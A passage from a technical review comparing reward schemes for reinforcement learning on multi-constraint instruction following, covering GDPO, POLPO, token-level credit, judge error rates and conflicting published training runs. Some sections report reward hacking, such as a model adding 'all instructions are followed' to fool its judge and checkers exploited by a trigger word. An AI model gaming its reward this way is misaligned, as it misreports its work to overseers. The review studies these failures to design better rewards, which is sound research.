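| B | −1.73 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.58 | −1.73 | −1 | −1.73 | −3.89 |

B and C no longer get the same advantage. B's is lower because it is the only response that breaks the length limit, while half of the group has the wrong tone. GDPO gives a constraint more influence when nearly all or nearly none of the responses meet it, regardless of how important it is to the user. A constraint that one response in eight meets counts as much as one that seven in eight meet.

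GDPO also distinguishes large gaps from small ones. In a group of four, a lone perfect response gets 1.73 if the others each miss one constraint and 8.66 if they miss all five. The final step preserves this ratio because it normalises the whole batch with the same mean and standard deviation.

Normalising each constraint separately, as GDPO does, doesn't always produce non-zero advantages when all responses in a group have equal totals. Liu and colleagues claim that it would for three responses with verdicts of 1, 1, 0 on one constraint and 0, 0, 1 on another. But the normalised values are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which sum to zero for every response unless the two constraints have different weights. The values also cancel for four responses that each miss a different constraint. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, claims more carefully that equal totals need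 not lead to equal advantages under separate normalisation.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with two or three rewards at a time. For tool calling, they used one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalising each reward separately with adding the rewards before normalising, on a model of the same size. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then declined when the rewards were added first.

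Normalising each reward separately doesn't prevent conflicts between rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward in about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. Giving the length reward only for correct answers prevented most of the initial fall.

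GDPO has shown no advantage so far on instructions with several constraints. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 three times with GDPO and three times with GRPO on the averaged reward. Instruction-level accuracy averaged 56.8% with GDPO and 57.1% with GRPO. On MulDimIF, the figures were 88.6% and 89.1%. GDPO did much worse on mathematics problems with added constraints. A smaller model trained with GDPO gave correct and fully compliant answers to 23.3% of these problems, compared with 30.7% with the averaged reward, though these figures come from single runs.

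The same study suggests a reason. Separate normalisation matters most when two responses each satisfy a constraint that the other fails. At the start of training, such conflicts occurred in about 9% of groups on the shorter lists and 31% on MulDimIF. In the other groups, the failures were identical or nested, so a better response satisfied every constraint that a worse one did, and more. Adding up the verdicts ranks these responses correctly without separate normalisation. Reward ambiguity therefore seems to be a minor problem on lists of up to five constraints but a more serious one on longer lists.

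*TRIP-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to agents that plan trips over many turns of conversation. Its training method normalises each constraint across the turns of one run before combining them.

### Learning from comparisons without a total

Yamashita and colleagues' own method, POLPO, compares responses instead of adding up the verdicts. It uses only pairs in which one response satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more. Among the parcel replies, A beats the other three and C beats D. POLPO does not rank B against C or D, because each satisfies a constraint that B fails and fails one that B satisfies. An averaged reward would put B above D.

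Each response gets a score based on how much more likely it is under the current model than under the original one. These scores define a probability for every complete ranking of the group. POLPO then adjusts the model to raise the total probability of all rankings consistent with the known comparisons. In this case there are three such rankings, all with A first and C above D, and B can take any of the remaining places.

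POLPO's instruction-level accuracy was 61.3% on the shorter lists and 90.1% on MulDimIF, 4.2 points and 1.0 point above GRPO with the averaged reward. Avoiding totals may not explain the whole gain, because POLPO also replaces GRPO's way of updating the model. A separate experiment on short programming problems compared full POLPO with a version that kept its update but ranked programs by the share of tests passed. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, full POLPO solved 44.7% of problems and the other version solved 42.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was smaller, at 67.9% and 67.4%.

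The strongest case for avoiding totals comes from a toy task in which a program must label the numbers 1 to 60 according to whether they are divisible by 3, by 11 or by both, with one check per number. Partway through training, the policy trained on the averaged reward passed 98.1% of the checks on average, but it had only a 0.03% chance of correctly labelling 33, the only number in the range divisible by both. The policy trained with POLPO had a 99.3% chance. This is a very clear example of constraint dropping, though filling three blanks in a fixed program template is far simpler than writing a reply.

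POLPO can't learn from groups in which all responses receive identical verdicts either. It had a signal in 47.7% of the initial groups on the shorter lists, the same share as the averaged reward.

### Credit for particular tokens

All the methods so far give every token in a response the same advantage. *Rubrics to Tokens* (RTT) adds a second advantage that varies within the response. A separate model, the discriminator, is given the response and one constraint, and estimates how relevant each token is to that constraint, from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the discriminator on 62,714 responses in which a strong language model had marked the relevant passages. Some of these responses broke a constraint, either because a model had made minimal edits to a compliant response so that it would break the constraint, or because the model that wrote the response was not given the constraint.

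RTT multiplies each token's relevance by +1 if the response satisfies the constraint and by −1 if it doesn't. It normalises these values over the tokens of that response, averages them over the constraints, and adds half of the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

token's advantage = response's advantage + 0.5 × average normalised token reward

Suppose Response D has 100 tokens, ten of which blame the courier, and the discriminator gives those ten a relevance of 1 and the rest 0. The token rewards are −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the normalised values are −3 and 0.33. Averaging over five constraints and halving gives −0.30 and 0.03. D's advantage under the averaged reward was −1.61, so the ten tokens that blame the courier now get −1.91 and the others −1.58, before the other four constraints are added. Tokens in shorter passages get larger adjustments,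 so if only five tokens blamed the courier, their normalised value would be −4.36.

*Rubrics to Tokens* tests this on three models with both response-level rewards, using the same 16,969 instructions as Zhang and colleagues' replay experiments. The table gives the gain in instruction-level accuracy from adding token credit, averaged over IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and AdvancedIF.

| Model | Added to the averaged reward | Added to the all-or-nothing reward |
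|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Token credit improved all 24 individual results, by 2.5 points on average. The largest gain is partly due to a poor baseline, because Llama's training became unstable with the averaged reward alone and its accuracy dropped sharply. The discriminator also gains knowledge from training data that stronger models wrote and marked, which the baselines don't have in this form.

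A control with random relevance scores shows that varying the credit within a response is not enough. With Qwen3-4B and the all-or-nothing reward, training with random scores gave an IFEval accuracy of 70.4%, below the untrained model's 83.4%. Accuracy was 83.0% without token credit and 85.2% with the discriminator. On IFBench, however, random scores did no worse than uniform credit.

Running the discriminator took 117.9 GPU hours over 500 training steps, which added 8.5% to the baseline's 1,393.4 hours. The 117.9 hours don't include training the discriminator or marking its data.

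### Constraints that no token decides

The token part of RTT's advantage disappears if all tokens in a response are equally relevant, because normalisation then subtracts the same value from each. The rules for marking the training data make this common:

| Kind of constraint | Satisfied | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Required element (the refund date) | Reinforces the tokens of the element | No relevant tokens, so no token credit |
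| Prohibition (not blaming the courier) | No relevant tokens, so no token credit | Discourages the offending tokens |
| Whole response (length, tone, number of bullets) | All tokens relevant, so no token credit | All tokens relevant, so no token credit |

Three of the five constraints in the parcel instruction are in the bottom row. Response B runs to 95 words, but token credit doesn't identify the excess. Response D leaves out the refund date, so it contains no passage to penalise, and the model can learn about the omission only from the response-level reward or from other responses that include the date. Token credit helps least with failures such as missing elements, which are often what a user would notice first.

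The credit disappears completely only if the relevance scores are exactly equal. A real discriminator might give the tokens of an overlong reply scores between 0.97 and 0.99. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make these meaningless differences as large as meaningful ones. This is low-variance amplification again, now within a single response. The published formula has no term to prevent it, although the code may have one. The experiment with random scores suggests that such noise could be harmful.

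Normalising over the tokens of all responses in the group would keep some signal for these constraints, because compliant and non-compliant responses would then get different values. *Rubrics to Tokens* includes this variant, but it scored lower in all but one comparison. Longer responses contribute more tokens and so dominate the mean and standard deviation.

Some constraints in the bottom row do fail because of identifiable tokens. In one example, an instruction asks for capital letters throughout and the response slips into lower case for a few words. The discriminator marks every token as relevant, although a simple script could find the lower-case words. A script could also mark every word after the eightieth in Response B. For hard constraints like these, the code that checks the response could also assign credit to each token.

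## Faulty checks, impossible constraints and optional criteria

The calculations so far mostly assume that checks are always correct and that some response can satisfy every constraint. Either assumption can fail in practice, and how much damage this does depends on how the reward combines the checks.

### How errors in single checks add up

Suppose each check passes a satisfied constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others. A response that satisfies all 20 constraints then receives the all-or-nothing reward only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the reward is the average of the 20 check results, its expected value is 0.95.

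The opposite error is to accept a broken constraint. If each check also does this 5% of the time, a response that breaks one of the 20 constraints earns the full reward 1.9% of the time (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹), partly because the other 19 checks must all pass. A perfect response is 19 times as likely to earn the full reward, whatever the length of the list.

Judge models can be far more lenient than this. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human experts on 200 instructions. Qwen3-32B, the judge used in the paper's training runs, caught only 21% of the responses that broke soft constraints when it assessed all the constraints at once, and 55% when it assessed them separately. Even code-based checks missed about 19% of the violations of hard constraints. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on single criteria, also finds that checking criteria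 separately works better. GPT-4o judged only 56% of the harder cases in that test correctly.

The table compares the expected reward for a response to 20 constraints under the 5% checks and under a lenient judge, which rejects 2% of satisfied constraints and accepts half of the broken ones.

| Constraints broken | All-or-nothing, 5% errors | Averaged, 5% errors | All-or-nothing, lenient judge | Averaged, lenient judge |
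|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 3 | under 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The lenient judge gives full reward to about a third of responses that break one constraint, and on long lists such responses are much more common than perfect ones. If a model meets each of 20 constraints 80% of the time, only 1.2% of its responses satisfy the whole list. The lenient judge gives full reward to 8.5% of its responses, and only about one in eleven of those meets every constraint.

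| Constraints | Full rewards deserved, 5% errors | Full rewards deserved, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% |
| 5 | 94% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 30% |
| 20 | 77% | 9% |

An all-or-nothing reward is therefore only as strict as its checks. If many responses pass every check on a long list, the developer should have people read some of those responses.

### Does averaging let in more noise?

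He and colleagues suggest that judge errors may be one reason why an averaged reward did worse than an all-or-nothing reward in their training runs. Averaging uses every verdict, so a mistake on any criterion changes the reward. They didn't test this explanation, but the error rates above allow a rough check.

Take one response that satisfies all 20 constraints and another that breaks one, and suppose the checks make 5% errors in both directions.

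| Outcome | All-or-nothing reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response scores higher | 35% | 63% |
| Tie | 64% | 23% |
| Flawed response scores higher | 1% | 14% |

Averaging puts the pair in the wrong order far more often than the all-or-nothing reward does, but it also puts them in the right order almost twice as often, because the all-or-nothing reward usually gives both responses zero. The expected difference between the two responses' rewards is 0.68 standard deviations under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.65 under averaging, so over many comparisons the two methods are about equally reliable for this pair.

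With the lenient judge, the all-or-nothing reward loses most of its protection against wrong orderings. The flawed response scores higher 11% of the time under the all-or-nothing reward and 14% of the time under averaging.

The suggestion fits better when all the responses in a group are equally flawed. If eight responses each break the same constraint, comparing them gives GRPO no useful signal. With a 5% error rate per check, the all-or-nothing reward gives all eight zero in 86% of such groups, so GRPO makes no update. Under averaging, random errors almost always make the scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. But if all eight responses are perfect, random errors cause spurious updates in 97% of groups under the all-or-nothing reward too.

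Chang and colleagues have some evidence that this amplification matters. They trained their model to search the web, using a judge that gave partial credit and sometimes graded the same answer differently. They ran the training with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Held-out scores were higher without the division at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 over the run, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it. A developer who averages noisy verdicts could therefore try removing the division before giving up partial credit.

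Judge noise alone thus seems too weak to explain a large advantage for the all-or-nothing reward. However, the calculation assumes independent errors, and He and colleagues' judge assesses all the criteria and gives an overall verdict in a single call. If it misreads the response, it may get several criteria wrong together. In the extreme case where a perfect response either passes every check or fails every check, it would lose the all-or-nothing reward only 5% of the time at a 5% error rate, instead of 64%.

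### Errors that the model learns to cause

Random errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker by J, the probability that it accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. In theory, a model learns in the right direction as long as J is positive. For the pair of responses above, the all-or-nothing reward built from twenty checks that each err 5% of the time has a J of only 0.34, although each check has a J of 0.9. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports programming experiments in which a small model solved 20.8% of problems after training with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

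Errors that the model can trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi survey 58 studies and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

He and colleagues saw a version of this early in their work. Their model learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. In one of their examples, the instruction is to write a child's party invitation with only five exclamation points. A model trained with an ordinary judge writes the invitation, then repeatedly counts its exclamation points and prints revised versions.

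The first remedy He and colleagues tried was a better judge. Human annotators marked whether responses to a set of prompts met each criterion and explained why. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on about 5,000 of these prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the model according to the share of its verdicts that matched the human ones. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when the judge makes no errors.

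| Judge | F1 agreement with humans |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, no extra training | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

A judge that scores 0.728 still makes many errors. If that score meant that the judge recognised each satisfied criterion 73% of the time, independently of the others, a response that met all seven of its criteria would earn the all-or-nothing reward only 11% of the time. Training worked better than that would suggest, perhaps because the judge's errors cluster in particular responses.

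The second remedy was to add two criteria to every prompt. The first is that the response contains no odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and the second is that it is complete and doesn't break off mid-sentence. He and colleagues say that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with example responses and give no rates. When asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, a model trained without the two criteria explained after each joke which requirements the joke met, then printed the set again with revisions.

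These added criteria work better with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives nothing to a response that fails either one. Suppose a prompt has seven ordinary criteria and the two new ones, and a response's self-praise leads the judge to pass two criteria that the response broke. Under averaging, the response gains 2/9 and loses only 1/9 for the self-praise, so praising itself still raises its reward. A developer who averages could instead use the two new criteria as a gate, giving no credit to any response that fails either one.

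However, a model gains more from tricking the judge into passing every criterion when the reward is all-or-nothing than when it is an average. If a response meets five of seven criteria, the trick raises an all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1 but adds only 2/7 to an average. An all-or-nothing reward therefore needs a judge that resists this kind of trick.

Averaging doesn't prevent exploitation either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weighted average over criteria. At intervals, they had three stronger judges recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept. With the weak GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during science training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B,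 it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

In the largest category of these errors, at 33%, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for a response that met only one. Splitting such criteria into separate constraints should help under any of the rewards, although it lengthens the list and, in an unweighted average, gives the two parts together twice the weight of a single constraint.

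### Training mostly on constraints that code can check

If judges are this unreliable, a developer could leave soft constraints out of training. Zeng and colleagues tested this with the training data from *VerIF*, in which 22.3% of the instances have hard constraints and the rest have soft ones. They used an all-or-nothing reward, which an appendix defines as the product of binary verdicts and contrasts with the average satisfaction rate. The table gives instruction-level accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

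| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Hard constraints alone gave better results than soft ones for every model, despite providing less than a quarter of the data. The abstract also claims that hard constraints alone consistently beat the mixture, but the mixture was slightly ahead for two of the four models. On CFBench, which includes soft constraints, the mixture matched or beat hard-only training for all four. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that soft constraints added little to the average and required a lot of judging.

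Zeng and colleagues blame the judge, partly because the soft-only model received about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only model but scored lower on the benchmarks. This is weak evidence of reward hacking, since the two models trained on different constraints and the soft ones may have been easier to satisfy.

In a controlled experiment, Zeng and colleagues set the reward to 1 with probability p during hard-only training, regardless of the response. Performance declined only when p exceeded 10%. They report that at 50%, IFEval scores were within half a point of those from soft-only and mixed training with a similar estimated error rate.

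How well training tolerates 10% noise probably depends on how often the model succeeds. In these runs, the average reward was above 0.5 for most of training, so most full rewards would still have been deserved. For the model that satisfies all twenty constraints in 1.2% of responses, the same noise would produce almost nine undeserved rewards for every deserved one. The model also can't learn to trigger random noise, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that the model can fool.

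### Constraints that no response can satisfy

Suppose the parcel instruction also said "do not use any digits". The refund date "14 March" contains digits, so no reply can satisfy both constraints. Every reply earns an all-or-nothing reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt about tone, length or anything else. A buggy check that rejects every reply has the same effect. If 1% of constraints have such a fault, 18% of lists of twenty constraints contain at least one.

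When the reward is the average of n constraint checks, a constraint that no response can meet only lowers the highest possible reward from 1 to (n − 1)/n, and the model still learns the other constraints. The same is true of a mixed reward, which acts like averaging when no response in the group meets every constraint. A contradictory pair does more harm, because the model can earn credit for either constraint. Training then favours whichever is easier to combine with the rest and teaches the model to drop the other.

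A lenient judge makes the all-or-nothing case worse. If a judge checks an impossible constraint and sometimes marks it as satisfied, every full reward on that prompt is a mistake, and the model can increase its reward only by causing more of these mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues remove impossible constraints by doing a short pilot run of about five epochs, or passes through the data, and dropping every prompt on which the model never earned a reward. This also removes some prompts that are merely difficult. If the pilot samples eight responses per prompt in each epoch, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 67% chance of failing all 40 attempts. The filter also keeps an impossible prompt if the judge mistakenly accepts even one response. Chang and colleagues instead test whether a stronger model can satisfy the list of constraints, so their filter is less likely to discard a prompt just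 because it is hard for the model being trained.

The second part of Zeng and colleagues' method keeps at most one soft constraint in each prompt. By the earlier calculation, when a lenient judge gives a response full reward, the response deserves it 89% of the time with one soft constraint and 55% with five. The judge was also less accurate when it assessed several constraints at once, and the limit avoids this. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over the same five benchmarks.

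| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6 |
| Hard and soft constraints, unfiltered | 57.3 |
| With the pilot filter | 62.7 |
| With the filter and at most one soft constraint | 64.8 |

The full method also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 62.0 to 70.6, compared with 65.0 for unfiltered training. Each training step for this model took 8.2 minutes instead of 19.6, mainly because there was less to judge.

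A prompt on which every response earns zero gives GRPO no signal, so it wastes space in the batch without adding noise. Much of the filter's benefit of 5.5 points may therefore come from replacing wasted prompts with useful ones, rather than from removing noise from the reward, as Zeng and colleagues describe it. In that case, the filter would help less with an averaged reward, because the model could already learn from many of those prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained only with the all-or-nothing reward, so their results can't show whether it does.

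### Criteria that a good response need not meet

A list can also contain items that are desirable but not necessary, such as an offer of further help in the reply to the parcel customer. Chang and colleagues found that such criteria led their model to write long, redundant responses. When they attached about ten criteria to each prompt, including optional ones, the model tried to cover as many of them as possible.

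They therefore score only conditions that a response must meet. With this rule, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training. They attribute the change to the rule, since padding earns no reward and can break a constraint. But they give no figures for the runs with optional criteria, so the difference in length between the two setups is unknown.

Either basic reward would encourage longer replies that cover optional criteria. Suppose four of ten criteria are necessary and the other six are optional. A short reply that meets only the necessary four earns 0 under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.4 under averaging, while a longer reply that meets all ten earns 1 under both.

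Giving optional criteria a small weight doesn't reliably solve the problem. If four responses all meet the necessary criteria and one of them also meets an optional criterion worth 0.01, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. Because GRPO rescales rewards within the group, training reinforces the last response as strongly as if the optional criterion had been worth 100 times as much. As the model gets better at meeting the necessary criteria, the responses in more and more groups will differ only on the optional ones.

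Mahmoud and colleagues measured a similar effect. In their data, criteria that reward including something carry 90% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carry 9%. After medical training with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's responses on 86% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Responses that met more of the criteria that reward including something also tended to be longer, but this is a correlation, and the researchers didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria.

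## Training runs that compare the rewards directly

The effect of a reward is easiest to see when researchers train the same model twice on the same instructions and change only the reward. Four sets of published runs compare the all-or-nothing and averaged rewards this way, with conflicting results about which is better. He and colleagues designed their runs to compare rewards, while Zhang and colleagues, *Rubrics to Tokens* and *ScopeIF* used both rewards as baselines for their own methods.

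The table includes only instruction-level accuracy scores. The last column gives the score with the averaged reward minus the score with the all-or-nothing reward, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Models trained | Scores compared | Averaged reward ahead | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 1 | −4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 21 | 17 | +0.7 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | 3 | 12 | 3 | −2.2 |
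| *ScopeIF* | 2 | 8 | 8 | +2.1 |

Averaging leads on 29 of the 44 scores, but all 44 come from only nine pairs of training runs, and scores from the same pair tend to be correlated. If each pair counts once, averaging leads in five and the all-or-nothing reward in four.

None of these scores has an error bar or is averaged over repeated training runs. *Rubrics to Tokens* averages over five responses per test prompt, as do Zhang and colleagues. This reduces the noise from sampling responses but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

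### Meta's comparison on AdvancedIF

He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts written by contractors. A fine-tuned model generated the criteria for each prompt, and their fine-tuned judge checked the responses. The test, AdvancedIF, has three parts, which cover complex single-turn instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply (carried context), and system prompts, where a developer gives a model standing instructions. A different judge, o3-mini, scored the test, so a model couldn't raise its score just by learning the training judge's quirks.

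| Training | Complex single-turn | Carried context | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Averaged reward | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixed reward (α = 0.5) | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 as printed, 52.8 as calculated |

The three scores for the mixed reward, in the last row, average 52.8, not the printed 55.7. The averages in the other rows are correct. The second version of the paper has the same figures. The single-turn score in the last row is also 55.7, so someone may have copied one number into the wrong cell. If the average is wrong, the mixed reward did worst of the three. If the single-turn score is wrong, it should be about 64.3, and the mixed reward came second, as He and colleagues say. The comparison therefore can't show whether mixing the rewards is better than averaging.

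The row for the averaged reward is odd too. Compared with no training, averaging scored 10.9 points lower on single-turn instructions and 13.4 points higher on carried context. All nine configurations of frontier models that He and colleagues tested scored higher on single-turn instructions than on carried context, and so did Maverick in every other row of the table. If the two scores for the averaged reward were swapped by mistake, the correct row would be 64.4, 49.8 and 46.5, which fits the usual pattern and leaves the average at 53.6. Nothing in the paper confirms a swap, but if there was one, averaging did not win in any category.

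With the scores as printed, the size of the all-or-nothing reward's lead also depends on how the categories are weighted. The published average weights them equally, but carried context has 736 of the 1,645 prompts. Weighting by number of prompts cuts the lead from 4.5 points to 2.0. If the two scores were swapped, the weighted lead would be 5.0 points.

The choice of test prompts can't explain gaps this large. With 402 single-turn prompts, the 16.6-point difference is about five standard errors, and the 8-point difference on carried context is about three. But each reward had only one reported training run, and the model trained on the averaged reward scored well below the untrained model. This suggests that something went wrong during training, because an averaged reward gives a model no incentive to get worse at instructions it could already follow.

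Reward hacking is one possible explanation. He and colleagues added two criteria to every prompt to discourage self-praise. These criteria affect the reward less under averaging, so the averaged run may have had weaker protection against reward hacking. Reading that run's responses would show whether the self-praise came back.

Errors in the criteria probably also put the all-or-nothing reward at a disadvantage. The model that generated the criteria matched human-written ones with an F1 score of 0.790, so some training prompts probably included criteria that the user never asked for, and these distort an all-or-nothing reward more than an average.

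### Does the metric favour one reward?

He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward won partly because the benchmark is scored the same way. The other comparisons don't support a general rule that training on a metric helps most with that metric.

Zhang and colleagues' scores also count only full compliance, yet the averaged reward scored higher in 17 of their 21 comparisons. In *ScopeIF*, it scored higher in all eight. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports the opposite result. On three of its four benchmarks, it reports constraint-level accuracy, which the averaged reward optimises, yet the all-or-nothing reward scored higher in six of the nine comparisons on those benchmarks.

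The size of the gap depends on the metric. On the test set that accompanies *ScopeIF*, averaging led by 2.3 and 3.5 points on instruction-level accuracy for the two models, and by 4.7 and 6.8 points on constraint-level accuracy. The overall averages in *ScopeIF*, 50.0 against 47.3 for the smaller model and 53.3 against 49.4 for the larger, combine both kinds of score. On full compliance alone, averaging's lead for the smaller model falls from 2.7 points to 1.1.

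In the same runs, the two metrics moved in opposite directions on IFHierBench, a benchmark of constraints that apply to particular parts of a response. The all-or-nothing reward raised the smaller model's instruction-level accuracy from 15.0% to 17.3% but lowered its constraint-level accuracy from 25.0% to 22.0%. This reward is the same whether a response fails one constraint or several, so the model isn't penalized for doing worse on responses that would have failed anyway.

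### Opposite results from the same data

The sharpest conflict is between the results of Zhang and colleagues and those of *Rubrics to Tokens*. Both trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on HiR-16K, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues' replay experiments, and they have three benchmarks in common. The table gives the averaged reward's lead over the all-or-nothing reward, and negative numbers mean the averaged reward scored lower.

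| Model | Benchmark | Zhang and colleagues | *Rubrics to Tokens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | +1.5 | −8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFBench | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MulDimIF | +1.3 | −9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MulDimIF | +1.3 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | +2.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MulDimIF | +0.7 | +0.1 |

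Averaging is ahead in all nine rows in Zhang and colleagues' runs, but behind in seven rows in *Rubrics to Tokens*. Many of the differences are tiny. IFBench has 294 prompts, so a half-point difference amounts to one or two prompts. Llama's 9.9-point gap on MulDimIF, by contrast, amounts to about 119 of 1,200 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' four exceptions were on other benchmarks. The all-or-nothing reward led by 0.3 to 1.3 points for Llama on CFBench and InfoBench, for Qwen2.5 on ComplexBench, and for Qwen3 on CFBench. *Rubrics to Tokens* also used AdvancedIF, where the all-or-nothing reward led by a little over one point for each Qwen model and trailed by one point for Llama. He and colleagues found a lead of 4.5 points on that benchmark, but there was hardly any difference for these three smaller models.

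### The unstable Llama run

Much of the gap in *Rubrics to Tokens* comes from a single run, in which Llama-3.2-3B trained with the averaged reward. The share of its training responses that passed fell sharply. At the same time, its word choices became more random, it moved quickly away from the reference model, and more of its updates hit the clipping limit. It finished at 68.2% on IFEval, down from 70.6% before training, while the all-or-nothing run reached 76.2%.

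*Rubrics to Tokens* links this collapse to reward ambiguity, but ambiguity alone can't be enough to cause a collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with the same kind of reward, so their reward was ambiguous too, yet their run reached 79.1% on IFEval and 77.6% on MulDimIF.

Another possibility is that averaging changes the model more at the same learning rate. In many groups, responses that would all get the same all-or-nothing reward get different averaged rewards, and GRPO scales even small differences up to full size. More groups then contribute to each update, some of them because of trivial differences or judge errors. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for drift would test this. Neither comparison tuned the settings separately for each reward.

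The collapse doesn't explain the whole result, because the all-or-nothing reward still led on six of eight scores without Llama, by 1.2 points on average. *Rubrics to Tokens* also repeats the comparison with token-level credit added to each reward. These runs were stable, including Llama's. The all-or-nothing version led on nine of twelve scores and tied on one, with an average lead of 0.9 points.

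The all-or-nothing reward has the higher average in all six pairs of runs in this set-up, although two of the leads are only about 0.1 points. In Zhang and colleagues' three pairs, the averaged reward has the higher average each time, by 0.6 to 0.8 points. This consistency within each set-up suggests that the conflict comes from how the two groups trained their models, and not only from chance.

### Possible causes of the reversal

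Several obvious explanations fail because the two set-ups match. The table adds *ScopeIF*, which has different data but similar training.

| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | *Rubrics to Tokens* | *ScopeIF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints per instruction | at least 5, about 7 on average | same data | 1 to 12, 4.8 on average |
| Responses per group | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | not stated for the baselines | GRPO | GRPO |
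| Judge in training | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS-120B, which can write and run code |
| Better reward | averaged | all-or-nothing | averaged |

Group size can't explain the reversal, since all three used groups of eight responses. The number of constraints can't explain it either, because the first two used the same instructions. The models also started with nearly the same ability. Before training, their scores on the three shared benchmarks differ by less than 3 points between the two papers, about what one would expect from different sampling settings at test time.

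About 38% of the constraints in HiR-16K are soft, so the training judge had a large influence on the reward. The two papers' judges are versions of the same model, but even a small difference could matter if one version accepts many more bad responses than the other. Neither paper measures how often its judge was wrong. Code checks the responses on IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF, so a lenient judge at test time can't have caused the conflicting results there.

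**Length of training.** Zhang and colleagues went through the data five times. *Rubrics to Tokens* trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 64. If that means 64 instructions per step, the model saw 32,000 instructions, or slightly less than two passes through the data. By the usual argument for partial credit, averaging should have its largest advantage early in training, when full successes are rare, but it did worse in the shorter runs.

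Zhang and colleagues' replay method uses a version of REINFORCE++, which normally scales advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. They don't say whether their baselines use it too. If they do, this difference in scaling would affect the averaged reward most.

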